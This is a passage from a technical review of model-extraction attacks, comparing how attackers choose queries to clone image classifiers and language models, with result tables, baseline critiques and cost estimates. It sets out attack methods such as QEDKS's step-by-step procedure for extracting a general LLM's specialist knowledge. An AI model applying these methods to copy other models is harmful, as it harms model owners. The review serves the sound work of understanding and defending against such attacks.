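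The score doesn't measure variety, so a prompt that produced the same picture ten times could score 1. On CIFAR-10, prompts made from class names scored about as well as Stealix's, but their images covered much less of the range of the victim's data and produced a much worse clone. Stealix gets its variety by evolving several groups at once.

### Stealix's results

The table shows the clone's accuracy with 500 hard-label queries per class. *Towards Few-Call Model Stealing via Active Self-Paced Knowledge Distillation* (Hondru and Ionescu, 2023) introduces the attack in the fourth row, which also assigns estimated labels to generated images it doesn't send to the victim.

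| Source of queries | EuroSAT | PASCAL | CIFAR-10 | DomainNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (Victim's accuracy) | 98.2% | 82.7% | 93.8% | 83.9% |
| Victim's training data | 95.6% | 34.6% | 76.7% | 74.6% |
| Knockoff Nets | 40.1% | 22.3% | 24.4% | 39.3% |
| Class names, with guessed labels | 39.2% | 25.7% | 27.1% | 27.3% |
| Class names | 51.2% | 24.0% | 27.4% | 31.9% |
| Stealix | 65.9% | 40.0% | 49.6% | 48.4% |

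On CIFAR-10, Stealix beat the next-best attack by 22.2 points. On PASCAL, it also beat an attack that queried the victim with its own training data, but only because that dataset has about 73 pictures per class, so the attacker using it ran out of images before running out of queries.

The Knockoff Nets baseline in Stealix was weak. Its attacker sent satellite images to the CIFAR-10 victim and CIFAR-10 images to the other victims, whereas Orekondy and colleagues used a large and varied pool. In ActiveThief, 10,000 random ImageNet pictures gave 63.8% agreement with a CIFAR-10 victim. ActiveThief used twice Stealix's query budget and a different measure, but its result suggests that ordinary photographs would have made a much stronger baseline.

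Stealix also compares well with generators trained from scratch when the victim returns hard labels. With hard labels, DFME reached 23.7% accuracy on CIFAR-10 after 20 million queries. With soft labels it reached 87.4%, but this fell to 76.4% when Zhuang and colleagues rounded its pixel values to the integers used in ordinary image files, because rounding can erase the tiny pixel changes DFME uses to estimate gradients.

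### What one real image per class is worth

Four versions of the attack give an idea of how much the seed contributes and how much comes from the victim:

| Images and labels | EuroSAT | PASCAL | CIFAR-10 | DomainNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variations on the seed, labelled with its class | 29.9% | 10.7% | 18.9% | 17.9% |
| Variations on the seed, labelled by the victim | 59.0% | 16.4% | 26.7% | 28.4% |
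| Prompts matched to the seed alone, labelled by the victim | 60.1% | 26.7% | 33.8% | 39.2% |
| Stealix | 65.9% | 40.0% | 49.6% | 48.4% |

The first version makes no queries. Guessing would score 10% on three of the datasets and 5% on PASCAL, so the seeds alone don't produce a useful clone. The last two rows differ in whether the victim's answers influence the prompts, so comparing them is the best way to measure what the attacker infers about the training data. The gain was largest on CIFAR-10, at 15.8 points, and smallest on satellite images, at 5.8, where the attacker had already learned most of what it needed from the seed.

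An attacker who has one image per class already knows what kind of picture the victim classifies. Finding an example of every class could also be difficult, for instance if the classes are 200 bird species with unknown names. Someone who recognizes farmland in a satellite image can download thousands more like it. *Attackers Can Do Better* found that relevant pictures from another source work very well, but Zhuang and colleagues didn't compare Stealix with an attacker who collects them.

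### Searching a diffusion model's internal codes

DiMEx, by Thesia and Suthar, needs no seed data. Stable Diffusion builds each image from a code of 4 × 64 × 64 = 16,384 numbers, and DiMEx searches for codes that produce useful queries. Searching over that many numbers is hard, so DiMEx searches for a much shorter list of numbers, θ, and multiplies it by a fixed random matrix A to get the full code, z = Aθ.

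The search uses Bayesian optimisation, a way of finding the maximum of a function when each measurement takes substantial resources. A statistical model predicts the function's value for each untested θ and estimates the prediction's uncertainty. The attacker picks a promising θ, generates images from z and several slightly altered codes, sends them to the victim, and updates the statistical model with the result.

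DiMEx maximises the entropy of the victim's output, so it searches for images that produce uncertain predictions, whereas INVERSENET and Stealix search for images the victim classifies confidently. Its queries look natural because Stable Diffusion generates them, but the search does not steer them towards the training data. Orekondy and colleagues got poor results when they rewarded the victim's uncertainty.

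The search also needs soft labels. The entropy of a hard label is always zero, so every code would get the same score. Thesia and Suthar nevertheless report results for hard labels, without explaining how the search would work. These are the hard-label figures for agreement with the victim:

| Victim's task | Attack | 2,000 queries | 10,000 queries | 100,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | DiMEx | 52.1% | 81.5% | 92.4% |
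| SVHN | Knockoff Nets | 45.2% | 68.4% | 91.2% |
| SVHN | DFME | 35.6% | 75.2% | 94.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | DiMEx | 41.5% | 68.9% | 83.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | Knockoff Nets | 35.4% | 55.2% | 79.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | DFME | 25.1% | 62.3% | 85.2% |

On SVHN, guessing randomly among the ten digits would give 10% agreement with the victim, and always answering "1", the most common digit, would give about 20%. DiMEx's clone reaches 52.1% after 2,000 queries, so it has clearly learned something, but it still disagrees with the victim on almost half of the images. DiMEx does better than DFME with few queries but worse with 100,000. Jagielski and colleagues showed with MixMatch that an attacker who has the right unlabelled images could do far better.

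The comparison with DFME is doubtful too. Thesia and Suthar report 85.2% for DFME on CIFAR-10 with 100,000 hard-label queries, while Zhuang and colleagues measured 23.7% accuracy with 200 times as many queries. The two papers measure different things, but that can't explain a gap of this size.

### When the class names are enough

An attacker who knows the class names may have little left to infer if those names describe the images well. In *Explore the Vulnerability of Black Box Models via Diffusion Models*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2025) generated 200,000 images for each task from prompts such as "a photo of a church". They trained the clone on these images, using the class in each prompt as the label, and only then queried the victim with some of them.

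| Victim's task | Victim's accuracy | Clone, no queries | Clone, after hard-label queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 93.9% | 80.6% | 81.5% (5,000 queries) |
| CIFAR-100 | 79.9% | 45.5% | 60.5% (150,000 queries) |

On CIFAR-10, 5,000 queries added less than a percentage point to the clone's accuracy, and 200,000 raised it only to 87.9%. The clone learned the classes mostly from Stable Diffusion. Whether this counts as extraction depends on the attacker's goal. An attacker who wants an accurate classifier hardly needs the victim here, but one who wants to reproduce the victim's mistakes does, and Shi and colleagues don't report how often the clone and victim agree. With soft labels, 5,000 queries raised accuracy to 88.8%.

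This study also casts doubt on Stealix's 22.2-point lead. When Shi and colleagues skipped training on unqueried images, their clone reached 47.9% on CIFAR-10 using 5,000 images made from class names, with hard labels. Zhuang and colleagues got 27.4% from class names with the same budget and the same victim and clone architectures, so differences in training or image settings probably account for much of the gap. Stealix would lead the higher figure by less than 2 points, though it works without knowing the class names.

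### Satellite and medical images

Class names make poor prompts when they leave out what is unusual about the victim's images. EuroSAT's classes include "River" and "Highway", and neither word leads Stable Diffusion to draw a view from space. To imitate a human attacker, Zhuang and colleagues had a vision-language model write prompts from both the class name and the seed image. It wrote phrases such as "an aerial view of a residential area", but the victim put only 8.8% of the resulting images in the residential class, compared with 71.0% for Stealix's prompt. Over all ten classes, the clone reached 55.2% accuracy with the vision-language model's prompts and 65.9% with Stealix's.

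Stable Diffusion can draw passable satellite images, so a better prompt solves much of the problem. With medical images, the prior itself is poor. Zhuang and colleagues tested two victims, one that detects tumours in images of tissue and one that grades diabetic eye disease from photographs of the retina:

| Source of queries | Tumours (2 classes) | Retinas (5 classes) |
|---|---|---|
| (Victim's accuracy) | 91.2% | 61.7% |
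| Victim's training data | 76.3% | 59.4% |
| Knockoff Nets, with CIFAR-10 pictures | 50.0% | 56.1% |
| Class names | 61.8% | 56.1% |
| Stealix | 62.2% | 58.0% |

On tumours, Stealix beat class names by only 0.4 points, and both were much closer to random guessing than to the victim's accuracy. Stable Diffusion struggled to produce anything that looked like a retina. The retina results are all close together, and even photographs of frogs and lorries came within 6 points of the victim, so this test is weak evidence about which attack is better.

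An attacker can also alter ordinary photographs until they resemble the victim's inputs in the ways that affect the model's output. *AI Model Stealing under Realistic Threat Models* (Zhuang, 2025) describes such an attack on medical models that combine images and text. The attack needs no medical images and doesn't depend on a text-to-image model being able to generate realistic scans.

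## How are queries chosen for language models?

Attackers who want to copy a text classifier usually take their queries from public text, and choosing relevant text helps a lot when they can send only a few hundred queries. For general-purpose language models, there is little evidence so far that choosing queries carefully works better than sending ordinary questions.

### What changes with text

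DFME relies on tiny changes to pixels, but words can't be changed by tiny amounts. The attacker can calculate how the clone's loss would respond to a small change in the numbers that represent a word, but the changed numbers rarely match any real word. A workaround called HotFlip uses this calculation to guess which word to swap for which. Krishna, Tomar and colleagues (2019), in *Thieves on Sesame Street! Model Extraction of BERT-based APIs*, tried HotFlip early on with limited success, then turned to much cruder queries.

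A general-purpose language model also has no single narrow task. It answers questions about law, cookery and code, so its training distribution covers a large share of everything people write. A clone might match it closely on recipes but badly on contracts, so *Bounded Behavioral Indistinguishability for Black-Box LLM Distillation* (2026) defines a successful copy only for a stated distribution of prompts, a query budget and a set of tests. In practice, the P that matters is the distribution of prompts on which the attacker wants to use the clone, and the attacker can choose it. They may still not know what to ask, for example when copying a model's knowledge of an unfamiliar field.

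### Copying classifiers with random words

Krishna and colleagues copied four models built on BERT, a publicly available language model pre-trained on a large amount of text. The attacker also started from BERT but had none of the victim's training data. Some queries were strings of random words from Wikipedia's vocabulary, and others were real Wikipedia sentences and paragraphs.

This wasn't enough for tasks that involve two related pieces of text. For entailment, which means deciding whether one sentence follows from another, the attacker made the second sentence by replacing three words of the first. For question answering, the attacker picked random words from the passage, put a word like "what" in front and added a question mark. One result was "How workforce. Stop who new of Jordan et Wood, displayed the?" The attacker therefore has to know the victim's task and input format.

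The table gives each clone's accuracy, then its agreement with the victim. The third row uses F1, a score out of 100 that gives partial credit for overlapping answers.

| Victim's task | Queries | Estimated cost | Victim | Clone, random words | Clone, Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of film reviews | 67,349 | $62 | 93.1% | 90.1% / 92.8% | 91.4% / 94.9% |
| Entailment | 392,702 | $388 | 85.8% | 76.3% / 80.4% | 77.8% / 82.2% |
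| Finding answers in a passage | 87,599 | $115 | 90.6 | 79.1 / 78.1 | 86.1 / 86.6 |
| Yes-or-no questions on a passage | 9,427 | $5 | 76.1% | Failed | 66.8% / 72.5% |
| Yes-or-no questions on a passage | 471,350 | $516 | 76.1% | Not reported | 72.7% / 84.7% |

The model for the yes-or-no task was the hardest to copy. Always giving the more common answer would score 62.1%, so the clone trained on 9,427 queries had learned very little. Training on random words didn't work at all.

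On the other tasks, random-word queries worked surprisingly well, but only in large numbers. With a tenth as many queries, the film-review clone reached 89.6% accuracy with Wikipedia sentences and 75.9% with random words. Hard labels lowered the accuracy of the Wikipedia clones by less than a percentage point on all three tasks where Krishna and colleagues tried them. The loss was probably small because these tasks have only two or three classes.

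Much of this success depends on pre-training. Krishna and colleagues also trained a question-answering clone that had information about individual words but had not been pre-trained on running text. It scored 79.5 when it learned from the victim's answers to real questions and 58.9 with the poorly matched Wikipedia queries, a drop of about 21 points, compared with 4.5 for the BERT clone. Atli and colleagues' traffic-sign experiments suggested something similar for images.

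### Why the clone does worse on its own kind of query

In the invented bank example, the clone did better on Q than on P. Krishna and colleagues found the reverse for question answering. Their clone trained on Wikipedia queries had an agreement score of 86.6 on real questions, but 59.2 on new queries of the kind it had been trained on.

This is probably because the victim's answers to nonsense are partly arbitrary. Krishna and colleagues trained five victims that differed only in their random seeds. Their average agreement with each other was 90.4 on real test questions, 53.0 on Wikipedia queries and 41.2 on random words. No clone could be expected to learn answers that depend on the victim's random seed.

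Krishna and colleagues then selected the queries on which the five victims agreed most. These produced better clones than the same number of randomly chosen queries. A real attacker has only one victim, but could perhaps use agreement between several clones instead. They left this for future work.

DisGUIDE and Dual Students seem to choose queries on which the clones disagree. But disagreement can mean either that the clones have something to learn or that the right answer is arbitrary. A useful query is one that the clones would answer differently but several victims would answer the same way.

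### Filtering public text for relevance

An attacker with only a few hundred queries needs most of them to be relevant. Dai and colleagues found that random words did not work well in their tests. Random Wikipedia sentences were also a problem when the victim was a hate-speech detector, because it could put 30 times as many of them in one class as in the other.

Their attack, MeaeQ, chooses better sentences before sending any:

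1. Write a short description of the victim's inputs, such as "This is a movie review."
2. Run a ready-made entailment model on every sentence in a large Wikipedia collection. Keep a sentence if the model gives at least a 95% probability that the description follows from it.
3. Choose a varied set of the remaining sentences by clustering, as Podhajski and colleagues did with graph nodes.

The filter in step 2 selects text related to the task, which may not be the kind of text the victim was trained on. For hate speech, one sentence it selected was a biographer's description of Nazi doctor Josef Mengele's antisemitism.

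The table shows agreement with victims that returned hard labels, averaged over ten runs. The two random columns differ in whether the attacker chose the sentences all at once or over several rounds.

| Victim's task | Queries | Random, at once | Random, in rounds | Uncertainty | MeaeQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hate speech | 191 | 45.2% | 44.3% | 53.2% | 75.8% |
| Hate speech | 574 | 47.7% | 51.0% | 78.7% | 81.0% |
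| Short film reviews (SST-2) | 201 | 67.8% | 73.9% | 74.1% | 82.5% |
| Short film reviews (SST-2) | 536 | 78.6% | 84.0% | 82.8% | 86.5% |
| Long film reviews (IMDB) | 120 | 53.4% | 55.2% | 56.3% | 65.3% |
| Long film reviews (IMDB) | 320 | 63.2% | 59.8% | 72.6% | 79.9% |
| News topics | 360 | 75.9% | 81.1% | 76.3% | 81.9% |
| News topics | 960 | 82.3% | 80.0% | 84.0% | 85.3% |

MeaeQ came first every time, beating the next-best method by 0.8 to 22.6 points. Differences in training or luck could explain a lead of 2 or 3 points, since the two random methods draw sentences in the same way and their results still differ by as much as 6. The lead was smallest on news, and Dai and colleagues point out that many Wikipedia articles read like news.

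The large lead on hate speech is more convincing. With 191 random sentences, the clone's agreement with the victim was 45.2% with almost no variation between runs, which suggests it gave every input the same label. Choosing by uncertainty worked much better with 574 queries, perhaps because the sentences the clone was uncertain about included more from the rarer class. Removing the relevance filter from MeaeQ made the clone worse at every budget tested. Removing the clustering mattered less as the budget grew.

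Random sentences from a related dataset can work about as well as MeaeQ. When Dai and colleagues attacked the IMDB victim with random sentences from the SST-2 film reviews, agreement was 70.8% with 120 queries and 76.5% with 320. With MeaeQ's Wikipedia sentences, it was 65.3% and 79.9%. Random text from the IMDB training data gave higher agreement than either, at 75.5% and 84.7%.

MeaeQ requires knowledge of the victim's task, which a public service would normally describe. Pal and colleagues' k-centre rule and Marich's selection procedure do not require this knowledge, but both gave smaller or less certain gains on text.

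Dai and colleagues also used ChatGPT as a victim, prompting it to act as a hate-speech detector. With about 1,500 queries, the best of ten MeaeQ clones agreed with it 85.4% of the time, compared with 76.6% for the best of ten trained on uncertain sentences. A real attacker might not be able to tell which clone was best. The prompt also limited ChatGPT to one narrow classification task, so the result is weak evidence of how well an attacker could copy its wider abilities.

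### Choosing which abilities to copy

Real campaigns against general models have targeted particular abilities. According to Anthropic, the campaigns it reported in February 2026 targeted agentic reasoning (planning and carrying out tasks with many steps), tool use and coding. Anthropic attributed over 13 million of the 16 million exchanges to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot and over 150,000 to DeepSeek. One sign of a campaign was many variations on the same prompt, all targeting one narrow capability.

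The scale has since grown. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) attributes over 151 million exchanges between May and July 2026 to Alibaba, with agentic tasks and software engineering among the targets. The experiments below use 100 to 10,000 queries. An attacker who can send millions may care more about covering the abilities they want than about getting the most from each query.

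### Exploring an unfamiliar field

Li, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Query-Efficient Domain Knowledge Stealing Against Large Language Models*, consider an attacker who wants a model's specialist knowledge but doesn't know the specialism. Their method, which later work calls QEDKS, gets the field's vocabulary from the victim:

1. Send the victim a few open-ended prompts that contain no specialist terms, and extract the names and concepts from its answers.
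2. Ask it to list only the concepts specific to the field, and keep those that come up again.
3. Write four questions about each concept, covering what it is, what types there are, what it does and what it is part of.
4. Have the clone answer the questions, and send the victim the one on which the clone is least certain.
5. If the two answers differ a lot, ask the victim to explain the clone's mistake. If the victim's answer covers several topics, add a follow-up question about each.
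6. Train the clone on the answers and return to step 4.

Every few rounds, the attacker also groups recent answers by topic and picks a question from the topic with the fewest answers.

Step 4 measures uncertainty by perplexity. If the clone's answer has n words, and the clone gave them probabilities p₁ to pₙ as it wrote them, the perplexity is

2^( −(1/n) Σᵢ log₂ pᵢ ).

If every word had a probability of 0.5, the perplexity is 2, as if the clone had chosen between two equally likely words each time. At 0.1 it is 10. (Models actually work with words and fragments of words. The paper's pseudocode also applies the measure to the question, while the text applies it to the clone's answer.)

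Perplexity has some of the same weaknesses as entropy. A question such as "What are the effects of inflation?" has many good answers, so perplexity may stay high even when the clone has little left to learn. And if the clone gives a wrong answer high probability, perplexity is low and the question ranks near the bottom of the list. Li and colleagues describe perplexity as a simple proxy for how difficult a question is for the clone, and use the topic groups to avoid relying on it alone.

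### Results with 500 queries

Li and colleagues compared QEDKS with two earlier attacks, Model Leeching and EvoKD, on three medical and three financial tests. The victim was a general OpenAI model, listed as ChatGPT-4.1. These are the accuracies for a clone that started from Llama 3.1, an open model with 8 billion parameters:

| Test | Victim | Clone before the attack | EvoKD | Model Leeching | QEDKS |
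|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical exams (MedQA) | 75.5% | 49.0% | 60.5% | 58.1% | 62.0% |
| Medical research (PubMedQA) | 80.1% | 55.3% | 72.8% | 74.3% | 74.9% |
| Chemicals and proteins (ChemProt) | 64.9% | 24.7% | 40.3% | 44.7% | 43.1% |
| US monetary policy (FOMC) | 67.1% | 41.0% | 43.5% | 48.5% | 54.0% |
| Financial headlines (HeadLine) | 88.3% | 78.7% | 80.9% | 80.4% | 83.9% |
| Financial sentiment (FPB) | 73.0% | 65.9% | 66.0% | 66.7% | 68.8% |

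QEDKS won five of the six tests. On ChemProt, it lost by 1.6 points to Model Leeching, which sends a fixed list of questions regardless of the answers. When the clone was based on Gemma 2, another open model, QEDKS won all six tests by 1.4 to 8.4 points.

Most of the improvement came from training on any 500 answers. Averaged over the six tests, Model Leeching, the simplest attack, raised the Llama clone's accuracy by 9.7 points, about 80% of the 12.0-point gain from QEDKS. It raised the Gemma clone's accuracy by 9.0 points, about 70% of the 13.0-point gain from QEDKS.

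Li and colleagues also understate how many queries QEDKS needs. They report that its 59.5% on MedQA after 150 queries already beat the final results of both rivals, but one of those rivals, EvoKD, finished at 60.5%.

### Were the baselines fair?

The comparison with EvoKD is weak evidence of how well EvoKD works. The original method writes new questions aimed at the clone's weaknesses. Li and colleagues removed this part and gave EvoKD the same 500 prompts as Model Leeching. Because the budget was also 500, EvoKD could apparently change only the order of the prompts.

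Model Leeching was tested more fairly and had one advantage. Its questions came from public collections of medical and economics questions, so the attacker already knew which field to ask about. This makes QEDKS's lead more impressive.

However, QEDKS may have sent more queries. The published algorithm counts one query per round, but a round can also include a request to explain the clone's mistake. The count also excludes the earlier prompts used to discover the field's concepts. If requests for explanations were common, the victim could have received several hundred queries more than the stated 500. Limiting each attack to 500 queries in total, including all of these, would have removed the uncertainty.

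The experiment also doesn't show that QEDKS can discover an unknown field. The victim was a general model, so there was no particular reason to expect an open-ended prompt without specialist terms to produce text about medicine or finance. The algorithm starts with concepts "from target domain d", so someone had apparently chosen the field already. A better test would use a specialist model and hide its field from the attacker.

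QEDKS both widens the set of possible questions and chooses among them. *MapSteal* (2026) explicitly separates these two steps. Its victim returns new topics along with each answer, and a scheduler divides the query budget fairly among the branches of questions that grow from the starting topics.

Li and colleagues removed parts of QEDKS to see what each contributed to the Llama clone:

| Version | MedQA | FOMC |
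|---|---|---|
| Full method | 62.0% | 54.0% |
| Without topic groups | 60.8% | 53.4% |
| Without follow-up questions | 59.1% | 52.2% |
| Without choice by uncertainty | 58.9% | 53.9% |

Choosing questions by uncertainty added 3.1 points on MedQA but only 0.1 on FOMC, where QEDKS had its largest lead with Llama. These figures contradict Li and colleagues' claim that this component matters particularly on FOMC. Even without it, QEDKS would have beaten Model Leeching on FOMC by more than 5 points, so the content of the questions probably mattered much more than the order in which the attacker sent them. Follow-up questions helped on both tests.

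### Six attacks with the same budget

*Do Defenses Against LLM Extraction Work Across Attacks?* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) compared six attacks at 1,000 queries each. The victim was a 70-billion-parameter Llama, and the clones started from the 8-billion-parameter Llama.

Four of the attacks drew the same queries from a fixed pool and differ only in how they train the clone. Requests from real chatbot users made up 80% of the pool, and the rest was questions on subjects such as mathematics, science and common sense. Model Leeching put questions from the pool into its own templates, and QEDKS wrote its own questions.

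The table gives average accuracy on six tests and a score for how closely the clone's answers resemble the victim's. Identical answers would score 1, and unrelated texts would score near 0.

| Attack | Source of queries | What the clone learns from | Accuracy | Similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SeqKD | Fixed pool | Victim's answers | 61.1% | 0.337 |
| SODA | Fixed pool | Preferring the victim's answers to a clone's | 61.1% | 0.338 |
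| LoRD | Fixed pool | Comparisons with the clone's own attempts | 57.4% | 0.289 |
| GAD | Fixed pool | A second network that tells the two models apart | 55.8% | 0.148 |
| Model Leeching | Pool questions in templates | Short answers cut from the victim's replies | 61.1% | 0.073 |
| QEDKS | Its own questions | Victim's answers | 59.1% | 0.349 |

QEDKS's answers were the most similar to the victim's, but its accuracy was 2 points below that of SeqKD, which trains on answers to questions from the pool. Liu and colleagues had switched off the part of QEDKS that picks questions by perplexity, so this result doesn't show that adaptive choice failed. Their version expanded three starting questions into 498 template questions and 499 follow-ups. The follow-ups depended on the victim's answers but didn't target the clone's weaknesses.

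The tests were also a poor match for QEDKS, which is designed for one specialist field. They covered general knowledge, common sense and school mathematics. For five of the six tests, the fixed pool included a few training questions from the same collection as the test. On the sixth, TruthfulQA, QEDKS scored higher than every other attack, but only by half a point.

The result was reversed when Liu and colleagues used Qwen models as both victim and clone, with QEDKS reaching 63.3% and SeqKD 57.6%. But the two attacks also trained their clones differently. QEDKS went through its data twice and SeqKD once, and QEDKS used a learning rate ten times as high, so each step changed the clone much more. The Qwen clone had not previously been trained to follow instructions, so it may have needed the heavier training regardless of the questions. Measuring the effect of the questions would require training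 clones on both sets in the same way.

A more basic problem with the Llama results is that the clone was probably close to its final accuracy before the attack, though Liu and colleagues don't report its starting accuracy. With 100 queries, the four attacks they tested at that budget were already at 59.9–61.7%. With 10,000 queries, three of them were less accurate than with 100, and the fourth had gained 0.6 points. Since a hundred times as many queries made so little difference, we can't learn much from these tests about which thousand to send.

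## How much does the choice of queries matter?

Choosing queries means deciding where the inputs come from and which of them to send. The source usually matters much more than the selection. In one set of tests, using the victim's own training images instead of generated ones raised agreement between the clone and the victim by 16 percentage points, while a method meant to improve the selection of generated images changed it by −2 to +5 points. The clone's starting network can matter more than either decision.

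### The case for prior knowledge

*Beyond Labeling Oracles* (Shafran, Shumailov and colleagues, 2023) makes the strongest case that an attacker's prior knowledge, meaning access to in-distribution data, matters more than their strategy. It argues that current attacks often work only because the attacker can already sample from the victim's distribution, whereas papers on extraction commonly assume that the attacker saves the cost of collecting data as well as the cost of labelling it.

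They illustrate the difficulty with linear classifiers that have 1, 5 and 9 parameters. A simple way to see the idea is to take a classifier whose input is a single number x, and which answers "yes" when

xᵏ + aₖ₋₁xᵏ⁻¹ + … + a₁x + a₀ > 0.

This is linear in its k parameters, a₀ to aₖ₋₁. It can have up to k cut-offs, meaning values of x at which the answer changes. Suppose real inputs lie between 0 and 1, with exactly one cut-off in that range. The victim returns hard labels, and the attacker knows only that every cut-off lies between −10 and 10.

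- With one parameter, there is only one cut-off to find. Repeatedly halving the interval locates it to within 0.001 in 15 queries. An attacker who knew where the real inputs lie would need 10, so ignorance costs little.
- With five parameters, there may be five cut-offs. Halving the interval finds one of them, but four of the five are in places where no real input ever falls.
- With nine parameters, eight of the nine may be irrelevant.

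With a few real inputs, the attacker would know where to look in all three cases. A deep network has millions of parameters, so its behaviour far from the training data could be much more complicated than in this example. But the example probably exaggerates the problem for deep networks, because its cut-offs can be almost unrelated to each other. An image classifier uses the same weights for teapots and birds, which is why photographs of teapots can help to copy a bird classifier.

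In another experiment, Shafran and colleagues replaced the victim's answers to out-of-distribution inputs with plausible false ones. An attacker with no in-distribution data then receives only false answers and has no real examples to check them against. As in the bank example, the clone can match every answer it has seen and still have learned the wrong function. This result is weaker evidence about ordinary victims, because the experiment deliberately breaks the connection between the victim's answers to in-distribution and out-of-distribution inputs. The defence would also work only if the victim could tell the two kinds of input apart.

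The results on CIFAR-10 don't depend on that trick. The victim's accuracy was 95.54%. An attacker with 10% of the victim's training data reached 79.21%, and one with 50% reached 92.09%. Extra queries helped greatly when the attacker had 1% of the data, but by at most 1.4% when the attacker had half of it.

The last figure is partly a ceiling effect. At 92.09%, the clone is less than 3.5 points behind the victim, so no strategy could add much. An attacker who doesn't know the training distribution is closer to the 1% case, where queries made a large difference. "Prior knowledge dominates" is a fair summary of the whole range, but it doesn't imply that an attacker with very little data can ignore their choice of queries.

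### What 20 million queries cost

Extraction saves money on labels only if

number of queries × price per query < number of labels × price per label.

DFME generates all its queries and uses 20 million to copy a CIFAR-10 classifier. The CIFAR-10 training set has 50,000 images, so the attacker sends 400 queries for each labeled image in the training set. *Attackers Can Do Better* puts Amazon's 2023 price for image recognition at about $0.001 per query for the first million, and less after that. The other price used below, half a cent, comes from the DisGUIDE estimate.

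| Price per query | 20 million queries | Cost per training image |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 cents | $20,000 | $0.40 |
| 0.5 cents | $100,000 | $2.00 |

If people labelled ordinary photographs for 5 cents each, labelling all 50,000 would cost $2,500, and the extraction would cost 8 to 40 times as much. The attacker would still need to collect the photographs, but pictures of cats and lorries are easy to find. Extraction could be the better choice for medical scans, where the attacker may have no images and a specialist's label could easily cost more than $2.

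The cost argument is much weaker against attacks that use a pool. At 0.1 cents each, the 60,000 queries in Knockoff Nets would cost $60, and the 100,000 in E3 would cost $100. An attacker who already has 10,000 relevant images could use the victim to label them for $10 instead of paying people $500. This would save money on labelling but not on data, which is the distinction Shafran and colleagues want papers to make.

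These sums also leave out the queries spent on failed attempts and on tuning the attack.

### Changing one factor at a time

*Attackers Can Do Better* comes closest to separating the effects of the clone's network, the source of the queries, the query budget and the method of selecting queries. It reports 180 attacks varying these factors on each of three CIFAR-10 victims, all of which returned hard labels.

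The attacker drew queries at random from one of three sources: the victim's own training data, CINIC-10 (a dataset with the same ten classes), or images that Stable Diffusion generated from the class names. The victim was trained from scratch, while the clone started from a network pre-trained on ImageNet. The table shows the clone's agreement with the victim.

| Source | 1,000 queries | 5,000 | 10,000 | 20,000 | 45,000 |
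|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Victim's training data | 82.5% | 88.5% | 91.0% | 92.4% | 93.4% |
| CINIC-10 | 71.5% | 82.2% | 84.7% | 87.5% | 89.6% |
| Generated pictures | 66.3% | 69.5% | 73.4% | 76.2% | 77.3% |

A thousand of the victim's training images worked better as queries than 45,000 generated images. CINIC-10 also worked well, but it combines CIFAR-10 with downscaled ImageNet images, so some of the attacker's queries may have been images the victim was trained on.

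For the generated pictures, the study also tested a version of ActiveThief's combination of boundary distance and k-centre. Across the three victims, this changed agreement by between −2.2 and +3.1 points with 1,000 or 5,000 queries. It added 3.3 to 5.2 points with 10,000 queries and 1.2 to 4.5 with 20,000. According to the paper, the method helps less with few queries because a clone trained on very few answers can't yet rank the remaining pictures well. With 20,000 queries, the attacker is already using almost half of the 45,000 pictures in the pool, which leaves less to gain from choosing.

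Another method sent the victim copies of pictures that had been altered slightly to lie near the clone's decision boundaries. Its effects were less reliable, ranging from −3.8 to +3.0 points.

The choice of network for the clone made a large difference when queries were scarce. With 1,000 of the victim's training pictures, a pre-trained clone agreed with the victim 82.5% of the time, compared with 51.0% for a small network trained from scratch. With 45,000 pictures, the gap was only 2 points. The two networks differed in architecture as well as starting weights, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of pre-training.

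It also helped if the clone and victim had started the same way. A small clone trained from scratch on 45,000 generated images agreed 68.3% of the time with a victim trained from scratch, but 51.0% of the time with a pre-trained victim that had the same architecture as the first victim.

The last factor was the victim's accuracy. Clones with the victim's architecture, trained on 45,000 of the victim's own pictures, reproduced 95–98% of its correct answers but only 21–51% of its mistakes. More accurate victims make fewer mistakes, so they were generally easier to match. Accuracy does not strictly limit agreement, although the paper describes it as a limit. In one attack, agreement reached 91.95% with a victim whose accuracy was 91.76%.

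An attacker without test data from the real task would also struggle to tell which source was better. After training on 45,000 generated pictures, the clone in the table agreed with the victim on 92.9% of other generated pictures but only 77.3% of real ones. With CINIC-10, the attacker would have underestimated the agreement, measuring 77.9% when the true figure was 89.6%.

### Did weaker attackers really do as well?

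The main claim of *Attackers Can Do Better* is that attackers with weak assumptions can match attacks that assume much more. Its clone reached 78.5% accuracy with 10,000 hard-label queries selected from generated pictures, while Dual Students reached 78.7% with 20 million queries. Two other generator attacks reached 84.5% and 87.9%, but used 8 million queries each.

The budget was smaller, but this attacker had other advantages, none of which Dual Students uses. The attacker knew the class names, had Stable Diffusion, and started the clone from a network trained on ImageNet. For birds, the prompts listed dozens of kinds, such as "swan" and "ostrich".

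It's also unclear how much of the 78.5% came from the victim. Shi and colleagues' clone reached 80.6% using generated pictures and no queries, although the set-ups differ.

The results with CINIC-10 are more persuasive. With 5,000 hard-label queries, the clone reached 83.0% accuracy, and the paper points out that this beats five earlier attacks that used the victim's own data. But those attacks had different victims, clones and training settings, so the comparison is only rough.

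These results are largely consistent with those of Shafran and colleagues. Both studies find that relevant data helps extraction a great deal, and they differ mainly on how hard it is to get. For everyday photographs, the results with CINIC-10 and Stable Diffusion suggest that an attacker can get it easily without having any of the training set. Neither study settles how hard it is to get for tasks on which public data and public generators are poor.

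### The network that the clone starts from

*Examining the Threat Landscape* varied the networks while keeping the queries roughly constant. The attacker sent 5,000 randomly chosen ImageNet photographs and received hard labels. Some victims and clones were ResNets, an older kind of image network. Others were foundation models, large networks pre-trained on huge general datasets and then adapted to a task.

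The table shows agreement when the clone used the largest foundation model, ViT-L/16. The owner and the attacker each trained only the last layer of a downloaded network.

| Victim's task | Victim built on a small ResNet | Victim built on ViT-L/16 |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 73.2% | 94.3% |
| Indoor scenes | 40.2% | 60.5% |
| Objects (Caltech-256) | 46.2% | 62.9% |

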